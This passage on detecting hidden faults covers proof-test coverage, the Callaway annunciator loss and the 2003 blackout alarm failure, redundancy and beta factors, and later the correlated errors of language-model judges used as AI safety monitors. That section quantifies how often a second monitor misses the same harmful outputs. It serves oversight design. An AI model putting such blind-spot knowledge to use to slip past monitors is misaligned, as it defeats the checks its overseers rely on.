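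The two-hour average covers only losses that somebody noticed and recorded, and Ibarra, an NRC engineer, acknowledged that plants did not have to report many losses. He also reviewed 319 reports of reactor trips (sudden shutdowns) from 1991 and 1992 and found none in which a dead annunciator window had kept operators from preventing the trip. He concluded that annunciator losses added little risk while a reactor was running, since operators have other instruments. He did not assess the risk during shutdown, when operators must do by hand much of what automatic systems otherwise do. More than half the annunciator losses happened during shutdown or at low power.

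Frequent testing also increases downtime. Suppose each test puts the device out of action for eight hours while the plant keeps running. Twelve tests a year take 96 hours, which adds 0.011 to the 0.004. If d is the length of a test, the total is λT/2 + d/T, which is smallest when T = √(2d/λ). In this example the best interval is about seven weeks, with a total of 0.014. Operators who know that an alarm is off can watch the instrument themselves, so an hour of known downtime is less dangerous than an hour of hidden failure. The best interval is therefore probably somewhat shorter than the formula gives.

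Tests should also be much more frequent than real demands. According to guidance from the HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the aim is to find dangerous failures by testing before a real demand exposes them. If the plant needs a device once in ten years on average and technicians test it yearly, only about 5 per cent of faults will meet a demand before the next test. If the plant needs it once a year, the share is 37 per cent.

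### What a test leaves out

These figures assume that a test reveals every fault, which few tests do. A technician may check that a shutdown valve starts to move but not that it closes tightly, because closing it would stop production. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, therefore split the fault rate into faults that a test can reveal and faults that stay hidden until a real demand or a complete overhaul. If the test covers a share c of the faults, and the owner replaces the device after a time L, the average becomes

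cλT/2 + (1 − c)λL/2.

If a monitor has one hidden fault in ten years, a yearly test with 90 per cent coverage, and replacement after ten years, its average unavailability is 0.045 + 0.05, or 0.095. More than half of this comes from the tenth of faults that the test cannot reveal, because they stay hidden for five years on average and the others for only six months.

| | Test reveals all faults | 99 per cent | 90 per cent |
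|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly test | 0.050 | 0.055 | 0.095 |
| Monthly test | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.054 |

At 90 per cent coverage, testing twelve times as often lowers the total from 0.095 to 0.054. Testing once a year with 99 per cent coverage achieves almost the same result. Control Global's *SIS*, a trade article on industrial safety systems, likewise treats higher coverage as a primary way to make a safety function more reliable.

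Coverage is also the least certain number in the formula. The maintenance schedule gives the test interval, but nobody can count the faults that a test misses until something else reveals them. Analysts often rely on expert judgement instead, and Lloyd, whose Swansea University research covers emergency shutdown valves, developed a method for handling the subjectivity of such data. Merten (2025), in *Safety*, writes that proof test coverage is often misunderstood or overlooked. If the true coverage in the example is 80 per cent, the probability of failure on demand is 0.14 instead of 0.095, and the yearly test results do not show the difference.

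The NRC's *Callaway Loss of Annunciators Event* (1992) describes a test that missed a failure because it covered so little. On the evening of October 16, 1992, an annunciator power supply failed at Callaway, a nuclear plant in Missouri. Technicians replaced it, but at 1:00 a.m. a short circuit blew the fuses on all four power supplies for the alarm contacts around the plant, and about 360 annunciator windows lit up. By 1:56 a.m. the technicians had replaced the fuses and the windows had gone dark. The operators ran a lamp test on every panel and took the result as proof that the annunciators worked, and the shift supervisor signed off the repair. But 163 annunciators were still not working, because five more fuses had blown in the power supplies for the system's logic. None of the system's 78 fuses had an indicator light.

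A lamp test checks only the lamps, not the contact on a pump, the wire from the pump or the power supply behind the panel. The staff also misread the dark windows. During the total loss, the supervisor concluded that only half of the annunciators were out because only half were lit, not knowing that an unlit window could be dead too.

Technicians kept searching the next day because of odd behaviour, including an alarm that would not stop flashing. That afternoon, operators tested equipment around the plant that should have set off alarms, but the alarms did not activate. Technicians found the five fuses at 4:30 p.m. and finished testing the system three hours later. The company learned that the control room had lost every annunciator at 1:00 a.m. on October 17 only when engineers reviewed the recorded data on October 19.

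### The blackout of August 14, 2003

A silent alarm failure helped cause a blackout that cut power to an area with an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The blackout began in northern Ohio, on the grid of FirstEnergy, the company that owned Davis-Besse. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs the afternoon minute by minute. In the table, a line "trips" when protective equipment disconnects it.

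| Time | FirstEnergy's computers | The grid |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | Last valid alarm; the alarm program stalls shortly afterwards | |
| 14:27 | | Star–South Canton line trips and reconnects |
| 14:41 | Primary server fails, backup takes over | |
| 14:54 | Backup server fails | |
| 15:05 | | Harding–Chamberlin line trips |
| 15:08 | Primary server restarts, alarms still dead | |
| 15:32 | | Hanna–Juniper line trips |
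| 15:41 | | Star–South Canton line trips and stays out |
| 15:42 | An operator tells computer staff that the alarms are not working | |
| 16:06 | | Sammis–Star line trips and the cascade begins |

The system had no alarm to signal that its alarm program had stopped working. When the primary server failed, the software moved all its programs intact to the backup, including the stalled alarm program, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Each failure automatically paged the computer staff, who did not tell the control room. At 15:08, three minutes after the Harding–Chamberlin line tripped, the staff restarted the primary server. Its diagnostics showed all the expected processes running, and nobody asked the operators whether they were receiving alarms again. *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, the report by NERC, the electricity industry's reliability council, concludes that a full test at that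 point would have found the dead alarm program.

The operators had clues that the alarm program had failed. According to NERC, scores of routine alarms would have printed on a typical day in the hour and a half before they began to suspect the program. While both servers were down, the pens on most of the control room's paper charts drew flat lines at the last valid reading, and there is no sign that any operator noticed. Outsiders also telephoned the control room. At 14:32 American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring utility, asked about the brief trip of the Star–South Canton line. The Perry nuclear plant reported what looked like line trips nearby, and regional coordinators asked about possible overloads. The operators discounted these calls because they had received no alarms.

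The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* reports that the alarm program stalled because two processes wrote to the same data at the same moment, which corrupted it and sent the program into an endless loop. The error was possible only during a window of milliseconds. The supplier, GE Energy, said that its customers had run the software for more than three million hours without triggering the bug. Its engineers needed about eight weeks to find the cause, and could reproduce the fault only by adding delays to the code. A proof test would almost certainly not have found the bug beforehand, but a single test alarm would have revealed the failure once the program had stalled.

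The regional coordinator, the Midwest ISO (MISO), had a silent failure of its own that day. MISO used a state estimator, a program that combines raw measurements with a mathematical model of the grid to calculate voltages and power flows. A second program then checked whether the loss of any one line or generator would overload the rest. At about 12:15 the state estimator produced a result with too large an error, because the model still showed a disconnected line as in service. An analyst switched off the trigger that ran the program every five minutes, corrected the model and obtained good results by 13:07, but then went to lunch without switching the trigger back on.

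MISO staff discovered the omission at about 14:40. Another line had tripped at 14:02, and MISO's model did not include the change, so the program failed again. Staff corrected the model and got the overload check working at 15:41. The outdated model, rather than the forgotten trigger, was therefore disabling the check when Harding–Chamberlin tripped, but the forgotten trigger had hidden the model's error for over half an hour. If the program had been running every five minutes, staff would probably have started correcting the model soon after 14:02. At the same pace, they would have finished at about the time Harding–Chamberlin tripped.

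Software was only part of the cause. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force names four groups of causes:

- FirstEnergy had not studied how vulnerable the Cleveland–Akron area was to voltage problems.
- Its operators did not understand the worsening state of their own system.
- It had let trees grow too close to its lines.
- The regional coordinators gave too little help.

The three lines that tripped between 15:05 and 15:41 were carrying 44, 88 and 93 per cent of their emergency ratings, and each touched a tree. FirstEnergy inspected its lines by flying over them twice a year, and the flights in spring 2003 had found fewer problems than in earlier years. The gap between a tree and the line above it is hard to judge from the air, so the inspections were another test with poor coverage.

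NERC does not count the alarm processor's failure as a cause of the blackout. It blames the decisions that left FirstEnergy without a way to detect the failure. Working alarms would have given the operators an hour's notice before the cascade, but it is uncertain whether they would have used it well, because FirstEnergy had not trained them adequately for emergencies. By 15:46, the only step that might still have prevented the blackout was disconnecting at least 1,500 megawatts of customer load around Cleveland and Akron, and it may already have been too late for that.

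### Heartbeats and watchdogs

If FirstEnergy's alarm program had sent a heartbeat signal every minute, and a separate computer had raised an alarm after three missed signals, the control room operators would have known before 14:20 that the program had stalled.

A heartbeat works like a proof test that runs every minute. For a device with one fault in ten years, a three-minute delay in detecting faults that stop the heartbeat adds less than one in a million to the probability of failure on demand. If a tenth of the faults leave the heartbeat running and are found only by a yearly test, they add 0.005, several thousand times as much.

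Engineers create hidden faults when they let one part of a program send the heartbeat while another part does the work. A process can run, answer status queries and still accomplish nothing, as the restarted alarm program did when it passed its diagnostics. Making the heartbeat depend on finished work is safer, for instance by sending it only after the program processes a test message from start to finish.

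A watchdog timer is a countdown that a program must keep resetting. If the program hangs, the countdown reaches zero and the timer raises an alarm or restarts the machine. The watchdog misses the fault if the program is stuck in a loop that includes the reset. A restart may also bring back the condition that caused the hang, much as FirstEnergy's program was still stalled when it moved to the backup. Automatic restarts can also hide a recurring fault from staff unless someone reviews how often the restarts happen.

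NERC's *TOP-010-1(i)*, a reliability standard for grid operators, requires a monitor that notifies the control room when the alarm program fails, and NERC gives the regional coordinators the same duty. An early draft called for an "independent" monitor, but NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) explains that the drafters removed "independent" for clarity. The monitor may therefore be part of the same system as the alarm program, as long as the two do not fail at the same time.

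That condition is hard to guarantee on a shared machine. At FirstEnergy, a monitor on the primary server would have had 27 minutes to report the stall before the server failed. If the server had instead lost power at 14:14, the monitor and the alarm program would have stopped together. A separate machine avoids this problem, but it can also fail, so it needs a monitor too. In practice the chain of monitors ends with a person who expects a signal at a set time and investigates if it does not come.

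### Test alarms and stale readings

An end-to-end test creates the dangerous condition, or a harmless imitation of it, at the sensor and checks that the right person receives the alarm. It covers every link from the sensor to that person, including the wiring and fuses that Callaway's lamp test left out. Seeded test cases check the monitors of AI systems in the same way.

Testing only a few alarms will probably reveal a widespread failure but miss an isolated one. Ten random tests have a 94 per cent chance of finding at least one dead window if a quarter of the windows on a panel are dead, but less than a 2 per cent chance if only one in 600 is. Informal tests at Callaway led staff to believe wrongly that the annunciators worked. Testing can also lead staff to dismiss a real alarm as a test, or to leave equipment disabled afterwards.

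The remedy for readings that stop changing is to timestamp each one and mark it on the display when it is too old. NERC recommends marking values that a sensor has not updated within a set period, values outside a plausible range and values entered by hand. The timestamp must come from the sensor, because if the display computer supplies it, an old value looks new every time the computer receives another copy.

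Data can also be too old for its purpose even when nothing has broken. MISO's tool for monitoring important lines got its information on disconnected lines from a data exchange, which some companies updated only once a day. NERC found that with current information, the tool could have warned of a possible overload on FirstEnergy's grid as early as 15:10.

Marking each reading with its age would not have caught the backup sensor in the cooling loop, because it kept sending new readings of 100. But real measurements vary, so software can treat a perfectly steady reading as a fault. If a working flow sensor's readings have a standard deviation of 2 litres a minute and the display rounds them to whole litres, the chance that ten independent readings are identical is about one in seven million. The check fails if the software smooths the readings heavily, or if the sensor sends a new value only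 after a large change, because healthy readings are then steady too.

### Fail-safe defaults and bypasses

Engineers can also wire an alarm circuit to stay quiet only while current flows, so that a cut wire or a dead power supply sets off the alarm. Callaway seems to have had this protection for only some of its annunciators. Some of the plant's contacts signalled an alarm by opening and others by closing, which is probably why the loss of power lit about 360 windows and left the rest dark.

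Engineers must decide which state is safe for equipment that acts automatically, and the answer may depend on the emergency. A valve that should open in one accident may need to stay closed in another. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 93-11* (1993) describes reactor safety systems that depended on only two power sources and had no coherent choice of what each automatic action should do when power failed. Software makes the choice harder to enforce because a program that hangs may leave its outputs unchanged, whereas a relay that loses current falls into a known position. The NRC's *IN 93-49* (1993) warns that software-based systems fail in ways that hardwired ones do not.

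Fail-safe circuits turn hidden faults into false alarms, and staff who get too many false alarms may bypass the circuit. A bypass deliberately disables an alarm or protective device, usually for maintenance. MISO's disabled trigger had the same effect. If technicians bypass an alarm twice a year and forget to restore it one time in twenty, they cause one hidden fault in ten years, as many as the device in the earlier examples develops by itself. With yearly tests, these forgotten bypasses add another 0.05 to the probability of failure on demand. If every bypass ends automatically after eight hours, they add less than 0.0001.

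Time limits on bypasses work badly if staff extend them out of habit, or if the alarm comes back on while a technician is still working on the equipment. Switching a function back on does not prove that it works. When MISO's staff restored the trigger at 14:40, the state estimator ran and failed. Staff should therefore test a function when its bypass expires, and the display should list the bypasses in force so that each shift can hand the list to the next.

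### Independent observers

A second organisation with its own instruments can notice what a control room has missed. FirstEnergy's computers kept sending accurate measurements to MISO and AEP after the alarm program stalled, so both had the information that FirstEnergy's operators lacked. MISO's computers registered the trips, but only as individual circuit breakers opening, and its staff had to look up which line each breaker belonged to. They did not learn of the Harding–Chamberlin trip until that evening.

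A second observer helps less if it tends to fail at the same time as the first. On August 14, FirstEnergy had no alarms and MISO had no working overload check for most of the same hour and a half. A second observer also needs the authority to give orders. FirstEnergy had not signed the agreement that would have given MISO that authority, although the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force thought that MISO should have issued orders anyway.

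AEP had neither of these problems when it called FirstEnergy at 14:32, because its instruments worked and it only had to report a fact. The FirstEnergy operator who took the call dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant. The Star–South Canton trip was an unplanned end-to-end test of FirstEnergy's alarms: AEP had seen the line trip, but FirstEnergy's alarm log had no entry for it. If the operator had asked why the entry was missing, FirstEnergy could have discovered the alarm failure half an hour before it lost the Harding–Chamberlin line.

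## Redundancy and common-mode failure

AEP saw the Star–South Canton trip because its instruments did not depend on FirstEnergy's alarm program. Engineers can build similar protection into a single plant by using several sensors to measure the same quantity. How much this helps depends on the rule for combining their signals and on how often the sensors fail together.

### Voting rules

In one-out-of-two voting, either of two sensors can set off the alarm. Two-out-of-two voting requires both sensors, and two-out-of-three voting requires any two of three. The table compares these rules, assuming that the sensors fail independently and that each gives a false alarm on one day in a hundred. Each sensor's fault rate λ and test interval T satisfy λT = 0.1, which gives a single sensor an average probability of failure on demand of 0.05.

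| Rule | Probability of failure on demand | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Single sensor | 0.05 | 3.7 a year |
| One out of two | 0.0033 | 7.3 a year |
| Two out of two | 0.10 | one in 27 years |
| Two out of three | 0.010 | one in 9 years |

A one-out-of-two alarm misses a real problem only if both sensors have failed. The probability of this is about (λt)² at time t after the last test, and its average over the test interval is (λT)²/3, or 0.0033. This is higher than the square of one sensor's average, 0.05² or 0.0025, because both sensors are least reliable at the same time, just before the next test. *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, gives the same pattern as downtimes: the first failure in a group stays hidden for half the test interval on average, the second for a third and the third for a quarter. A two-out-of-three alarm stops working if both sensors in any of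 the three possible pairs have failed, so its probability of failure is three times that of a one-out-of-two alarm.

One-out-of-two voting misses one-fifteenth as many problems as a single sensor but raises twice as many false alarms. Two-out-of-two voting raises fewer false alarms than a single sensor but misses twice as many problems. Two-out-of-three voting reduces both kinds of error, so engineers often pay for a third sensor.

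### Losing redundancy unnoticed

When one sensor of a one-out-of-two pair fails silently, the alarm still works and the operators see no change. With yearly tests and an average of one fault per sensor every ten years, about 9 per cent of such pairs are running on one sensor at any time. If nobody tests a pair for ten years, there is a 47 per cent chance that only one sensor has failed and a 40 per cent chance that both have.

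The system therefore has to issue a separate notice for the first failure, even though the plant has lost nothing yet. Suppose it reports every sensor fault immediately and staff repair the sensor within a week. Each sensor is then out for about 0.0019 of the time, and two independent sensors are out together for about 0.000004 of the time instead of 0.0033. The notice is useful only if the remaining copy is healthy. FirstEnergy's backup server was not, because it had taken over the stalled alarm program.

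In a two-out-of-three system, the effect of the first failure depends on how the sensor fails. If it freezes at a healthy reading, both of the other sensors must detect a problem to trigger the alarm, so the system becomes as likely to miss one as a two-out-of-two pair. If it sticks in the alarm state, either of the others can trigger the alarm alone, and false alarms rise from one every nine years to seven a year. Staff will soon notice the extra alarms, but a frozen sensor may go unnoticed until the next test.

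Software can detect many first failures by comparing the sensors' readings. But in the cooling loop, the frozen backup's reading matched the main sensor's until the flow began to fall in week 20. Comparison also fails when both sensors are wrong in the same way.

### The beta factor

Engineers describe common-mode failures with the beta factor, written β, which is the share of a component's failures that strike all copies together. It splits the fault rate into an independent part, (1 − β)λ, and a shared part, βλ. For a one-out-of-two pair, the average probability of failure on demand becomes

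[(1 − β)λT]²/3 + βλT/2.

The second term is the formula for a single device, because a shared cause makes the pair behave like one sensor. With λT = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.0027 and the second is 0.005. The total of 0.0077 is more than twice the 0.0033 for independent sensors, although only a tenth of the failures are shared. Adding a third sensor, with any one of the three able to raise the alarm, cuts the first term to about 0.0002 but lowers the total only to about 0.0052, and adding more sensors cannot bring the total below 0.005.

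Shared causes may be built into the equipment or arise from how people install and maintain it. Sensors with the same design or software version share its flaws. One failed power supply disables everything connected to it, as the blown fuses at Callaway did, and sensors in the same location overheat or flood together. If a technician calibrates two sensors against the same faulty reference, both will be wrong by the same amount. A maintenance crew that misunderstands a procedure will probably repeat the mistake on every redundant unit.

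One defence that costs almost nothing is to stagger the sensor tests. Suppose technicians still test each sensor once a year, but test the two six months apart instead of on the same day. A shared failure then disables the pair for three months on average instead of six, because the next test of either sensor restores one of them. The shared term falls to 0.0025 and the total to about 0.0042, a larger reduction here than buying a third sensor would achieve. Staggering also makes it less likely that one crew will damage both sensors in the same way on the same day.

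### Where estimates of beta come from

Shared failures are rare, so a single plant seldom has enough to estimate β. The NRC maintains a database of common-cause failures at American reactors, and *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) gives parameters calculated from its data through 2020. American reactor studies often use alpha factors instead of β. An alpha factor is the share of failure events that disable exactly *k* members of a group. Suppose that 96 of 100 failure events in pairs of sensors disable one sensor and four disable both. Each position in the pair then has 48 failures of its own and four shared ones, so β is 4/52, or 7.7 per cent.

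With so few shared events, the estimate is imprecise. For four shared events in 100, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 1 to 10 per cent, which corresponds to a β between 2 and 18 per cent. The shared term in the sensor example could then be between 0.001 and 0.009. Idaho National Laboratory's *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* therefore provides distributions rather than single values. Analysts can start from a generic distribution and update it with the few events recorded for the equipment they are studying.

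Analysts also have to judge whether two failures had the same cause, and a β estimated in one setting may not apply in another. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) gives separate beta factors and checklists for different types of equipment, derived from operating experience in the Norwegian petroleum industry. Nuclear and petroleum figures give at best a rough idea of β for two temperature sensors in an AI data centre.

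The plain beta factor also assumes that a shared cause disables every copy. In practice it may disable only two sensors out of three, which defeats two-out-of-three voting but not a system in which any one sensor can raise the alarm. *Use of the PDS method for railway applications*, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, describes a correction factor that depends on the voting rule. In the version in Groot's *Simplified formulae for complex architectures* (2025), the shared-cause term doubles for two-out-of-three voting, which raises the example's probability of failure on demand from 0.013 under the plain beta factor to 0.020.

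### Programs written independently

Identical copies of a program contain identical bugs, so running a second copy gives no protection against them. N-version programming tries to solve this by having separate teams write the program from one specification and taking a vote among the versions' outputs. The method has always been expensive, since N versions cost about N times as much as one. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started experimenting with it again because language models have made programs much cheaper to write.

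The calculations behind the method depended on the assumption that versions written independently would also fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave the same specification for a small anti-missile program to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program had to read simulated radar echoes, evaluate 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests before the experiment, in which every version ran on the same million random inputs. The researchers counted any difference from a thoroughly tested reference program as a failure.

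The versions were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. The difference is about 100 standard deviations. On two inputs, eight of the 27 versions failed. One Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one Irvine program 936 times. Their failures coincided 325 times, compared with about two expected if they were independent.

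The shared faults were mostly subtle misunderstandings of the mathematics. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the computer rounds numbers. When checking whether three points lie on a line, more than one programmer remembered that the angle between them could be zero but forgot that it could be 180 degrees. In questionnaires, the students also named much the same parts of the problem as the hardest. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may lead different people to make the same error, or that testing removes the random mistakes and leaves the shared ones.

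### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avižienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming and first author of the taxonomy of faults and errors, rejected the finding, as did several of his former students. They argued that the experiment had tested a careless classroom process rather than the disciplined method they had developed at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). They also thought the program was too small and the 200 acceptance tests too few. In their own later experiment, the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

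Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the students had tested their programs before the 200 acceptance tests, and that the resulting failure rates were lower than any UCLA had published. They pointed out that the UCLA specification ran to 64 pages, against six for theirs, because it prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the programmers less room to differ. They also objected to counting identical faults, because versions with different faults can still fail on the same input, and the UCLA team had not reported a test for that.

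The independent evidence favours Knight and Leveson on the narrow question of whether programs fail independently. A NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, also rejected independence, even though one of their critics, John Kelly, was on the team. It is less clear whether a stricter process would reduce shared failures, because nobody in the dispute had compared two processes on the same problem.

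Diversity greatly reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment, and they did not conclude that it was useless. Single versions failed on 0.0007 of inputs on average, while groups of three with majority voting failed on 0.00004, about 17 times less often. In the NASA study, the rate fell from 0.006 to 0.0002, a factor of 30. If the versions in the 1986 experiment had failed independently, voting would have cut the rate to about 0.000001, so a designer who assumed independence would have expected more than 30 times fewer failures than occurred. The benefit varies a lot between experiments. In an early UCLA experiment, voting lowered the failure rate only from 0.27 to 0.20, though its 100 inputs may have been chosen to be difficult.

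The 30-fold overestimate matters most where the required reliability is highest. American aviation rules, for example, in practice allow critical systems no more than one failure in a billion hours of operation, or about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at that level.

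Two versions of a program can also be useful without a vote. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set amount for too long. The crew could then land using backup procedures. The Swedish state railways turned signals red when two programs disagreed. Both arrangements need a safe state, and neither protects against the two programs making the same mistake.

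### Language models that make the same mistakes

AI companies increasingly use one language model to check another's output, or have a panel of models vote. The models come from different companies, much as the student programs came from different universities. Several studies have measured how much the models' errors overlap.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. They excluded correct answers because two accurate models agree on most of those anyway. On Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford University, pairs drawn from 71 models agreed on 60 per cent of these questions, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have more options, the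 figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

Random choice is a low baseline for shared errors, because a tempting wrong option attracts many solvers, whether human or machine and however they were trained. A vote still fails if most of its members choose that option. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often in their errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

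Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, grading other models against its answers. The judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked shared mistakes as correct, and it understated the accuracy of models better than itself.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from an older measure called error consistency:

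k = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected by chance from their accuracies. For two models that are each 90 per cent accurate, c_exp is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. If they are both right or both wrong on 91 per cent of questions, k is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Both are then wrong on 5.5 per cent of questions, compared with 1 per cent if their errors were independent, so the second model is also wrong on 55 per cent of the questions the first gets wrong.

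Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues therefore devised CAPA, which keeps the form of the equation but replaces c_obs with the probability that the two models would choose the same option. For each question, CAPA multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products. The chance term assumes that each model spreads its remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. A CAPA of zero means that the models agree no more than independent models with the same accuracies would.

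The researchers then had nine models mark free-text answers from 39 others without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model as 71 per cent correct and a Llama model as 67 per cent correct, although the Llama model had scored ten points higher on a multiple-choice version of the test. Across 130 models, more accurate models were more similar to each other, even when they came from different developers. These are correlations, and the similarity scores come from multiple-choice questions, so the study doesn't establish why the errors converge or how far the problem extends to open-ended work.

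### How many judges a panel is worth

Two studies from 2026 convert this overlap into an effective number of judges. If n judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, then

n_eff = n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The average error rate of the n judges varies from sample to sample as much as that of n_eff independent judges would. As n grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ, so extra judges can reduce this variation only so far, much as β limits how far extra sensors can lower the failure probability.

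Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0 per cent of 1,000 questions and its best member on 71.8 per cent. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimous and wrong. Some of these errors are debatable, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and many of the questions divided the people too.

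In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked judges, including three recent models from different companies, which of two responses was better. The table gives results for 400 response pairs from a public benchmark.

| Panel | Judges | Mean accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
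| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All of the above | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three strongest models gained only about a percentage point by voting, whereas three independent judges, each 92 per cent accurate, would have reached about 98 per cent. Adding the small open models to the six stronger ones doubled the effective number of independent judges and raised accuracy by 1.5 points, but the larger panel was still less accurate than the trio. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the panel of 11 was the most accurate, at 71.3 per cent, but this was barely better than the trio's average member.

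A panel of judges can have a low average correlation and still be unreliable. Hossain and colleagues simulated errors concentrated among judges that tend to prefer a response because of its position. As these errors increased, the effective number of judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0, while the majority's decisions became less reliable.

### Choosing a second judge

Suppose that a monitor misses 10 per cent of harmful outputs, and a company adds a second model and flags an output if either model objects. This is one-out-of-two voting. If the models miss shares p₁ and p₂ of harmful outputs, and their errors have correlation ρ, both miss a share

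p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

An independent second model that also misses 10 per cent would cut the misses to 1 per cent. With the trio's correlation of 0.56, the misses would fall only to 6 per cent, so multiplying the two miss rates would underestimate the remaining risk sixfold.

A weaker model may be the better addition. The small open models were wrong on 34 per cent of pairs, but their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the stronger models. Adding one of them would cut the misses to 4.4 per cent. However, a judge that also misjudged a third of the harmless outputs would flood reviewers with false alarms. These figures are only an illustration, because the correlations come from comparing pairs of responses, not from flagging harmful ones.

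A company can measure the overlap directly by giving both models seeded test cases and counting how many of the first model's misses the second model catches. A precise estimate requires many cases. If the first model misses 10 per cent of harmful cases, a test with 100 of them will produce about ten misses. If the second model catches five of those, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 81 per cent. Narrowing that range to about ten points either way takes roughly 1,000 harmful test cases.

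## Fault-tree analysis

The formulas for pairs of sensors cover only sensor failures. A drop in cooling also goes unnoticed if the alarm server is down or the operator misses the alarm, and a better pair of sensors helps little if most drops go unnoticed for these reasons. A fault tree is a diagram that uses AND and OR gates to show how combinations of smaller failures cause one unwanted event. Engineers use it to include all these failures in one calculation and see which matter most.

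Bell Laboratories introduced fault-tree analysis in 1962 and Boeing adapted it for aerospace, according to *JFTA-Bench* (2026). NASA's manual, *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), describes a long gap in the agency's use of the method. Early in the Apollo programme, someone calculated the chance of sending astronauts to the Moon and bringing them back safely. The result was so low that it discouraged NASA from using numerical risk analysis until after the *Challenger* accident.

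In the meantime NASA relied on failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which takes one component at a time and traces the consequences of its failure. This works badly for latent faults. An FMEA of the cooling loop would list a frozen backup sensor as having no effect, because the main sensor still works. A fault tree starts with the unwanted event and traces back to its causes, so it includes combinations of failures.

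### Building the tree

The analyst begins by defining the unwanted event, called the top event. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that analysts get this wrong surprisingly often, and they recommend first writing down what counts as success. For a row of AI servers, success might mean that whenever the coolant flow falls below 85 litres a minute, somebody acts within half an hour. The top event is then a fall below that rate with no action within half an hour. "Cooling problem" would be too vague, because two analysts could build different trees for it.

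The analyst also has to decide where the system ends and how much detail to include. The NRC's *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) uses a telephone as an example. If the bell is too quiet, the analysis can stop at the instrument, but if there is static on the line, it must extend well beyond the instrument. The handbook advises stopping at components for which the analyst can get failure data. In the server row, that means treating a flow sensor as one item and ignoring the parts on its circuit board.

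The analyst then works down from the top event, asking at each step only for the immediate causes. These small steps make it harder to skip a cause. The NASA manual illustrates this with a tap that gives no water. Either the tap is blocked or no water is reaching it. The analyst follows each possibility back one step at a time, and only later reaches causes such as the water company turning off the supply.

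For the server row, the result is a small tree:

- Cooling degrades and nobody responds in time (AND)
  - Cooling degrades
  - Nobody responds in time (OR)
    - The sensor pair gives no signal (OR)
      - Both sensors fail separately (AND)
        - Sensor A fails
        - Sensor B fails
      - A shared cause disables both sensors
    - The alarm server is down
    - The operator misses the alarm

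The event above an AND gate happens only if all the events below it happen. For two events, its probability is P(A) × P(B|A), where P(B|A) is the probability of B given that A has happened. If the events are independent, this is P(A) × P(B). The event above an OR gate happens if at least one of the events below it happens. For two events, its probability is P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). The last term is small when both probabilities are small, so analysts often leave it out. Events at the bottom of the tree, which the analyst does not break down further, are called basic events.

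### Minimal cut sets

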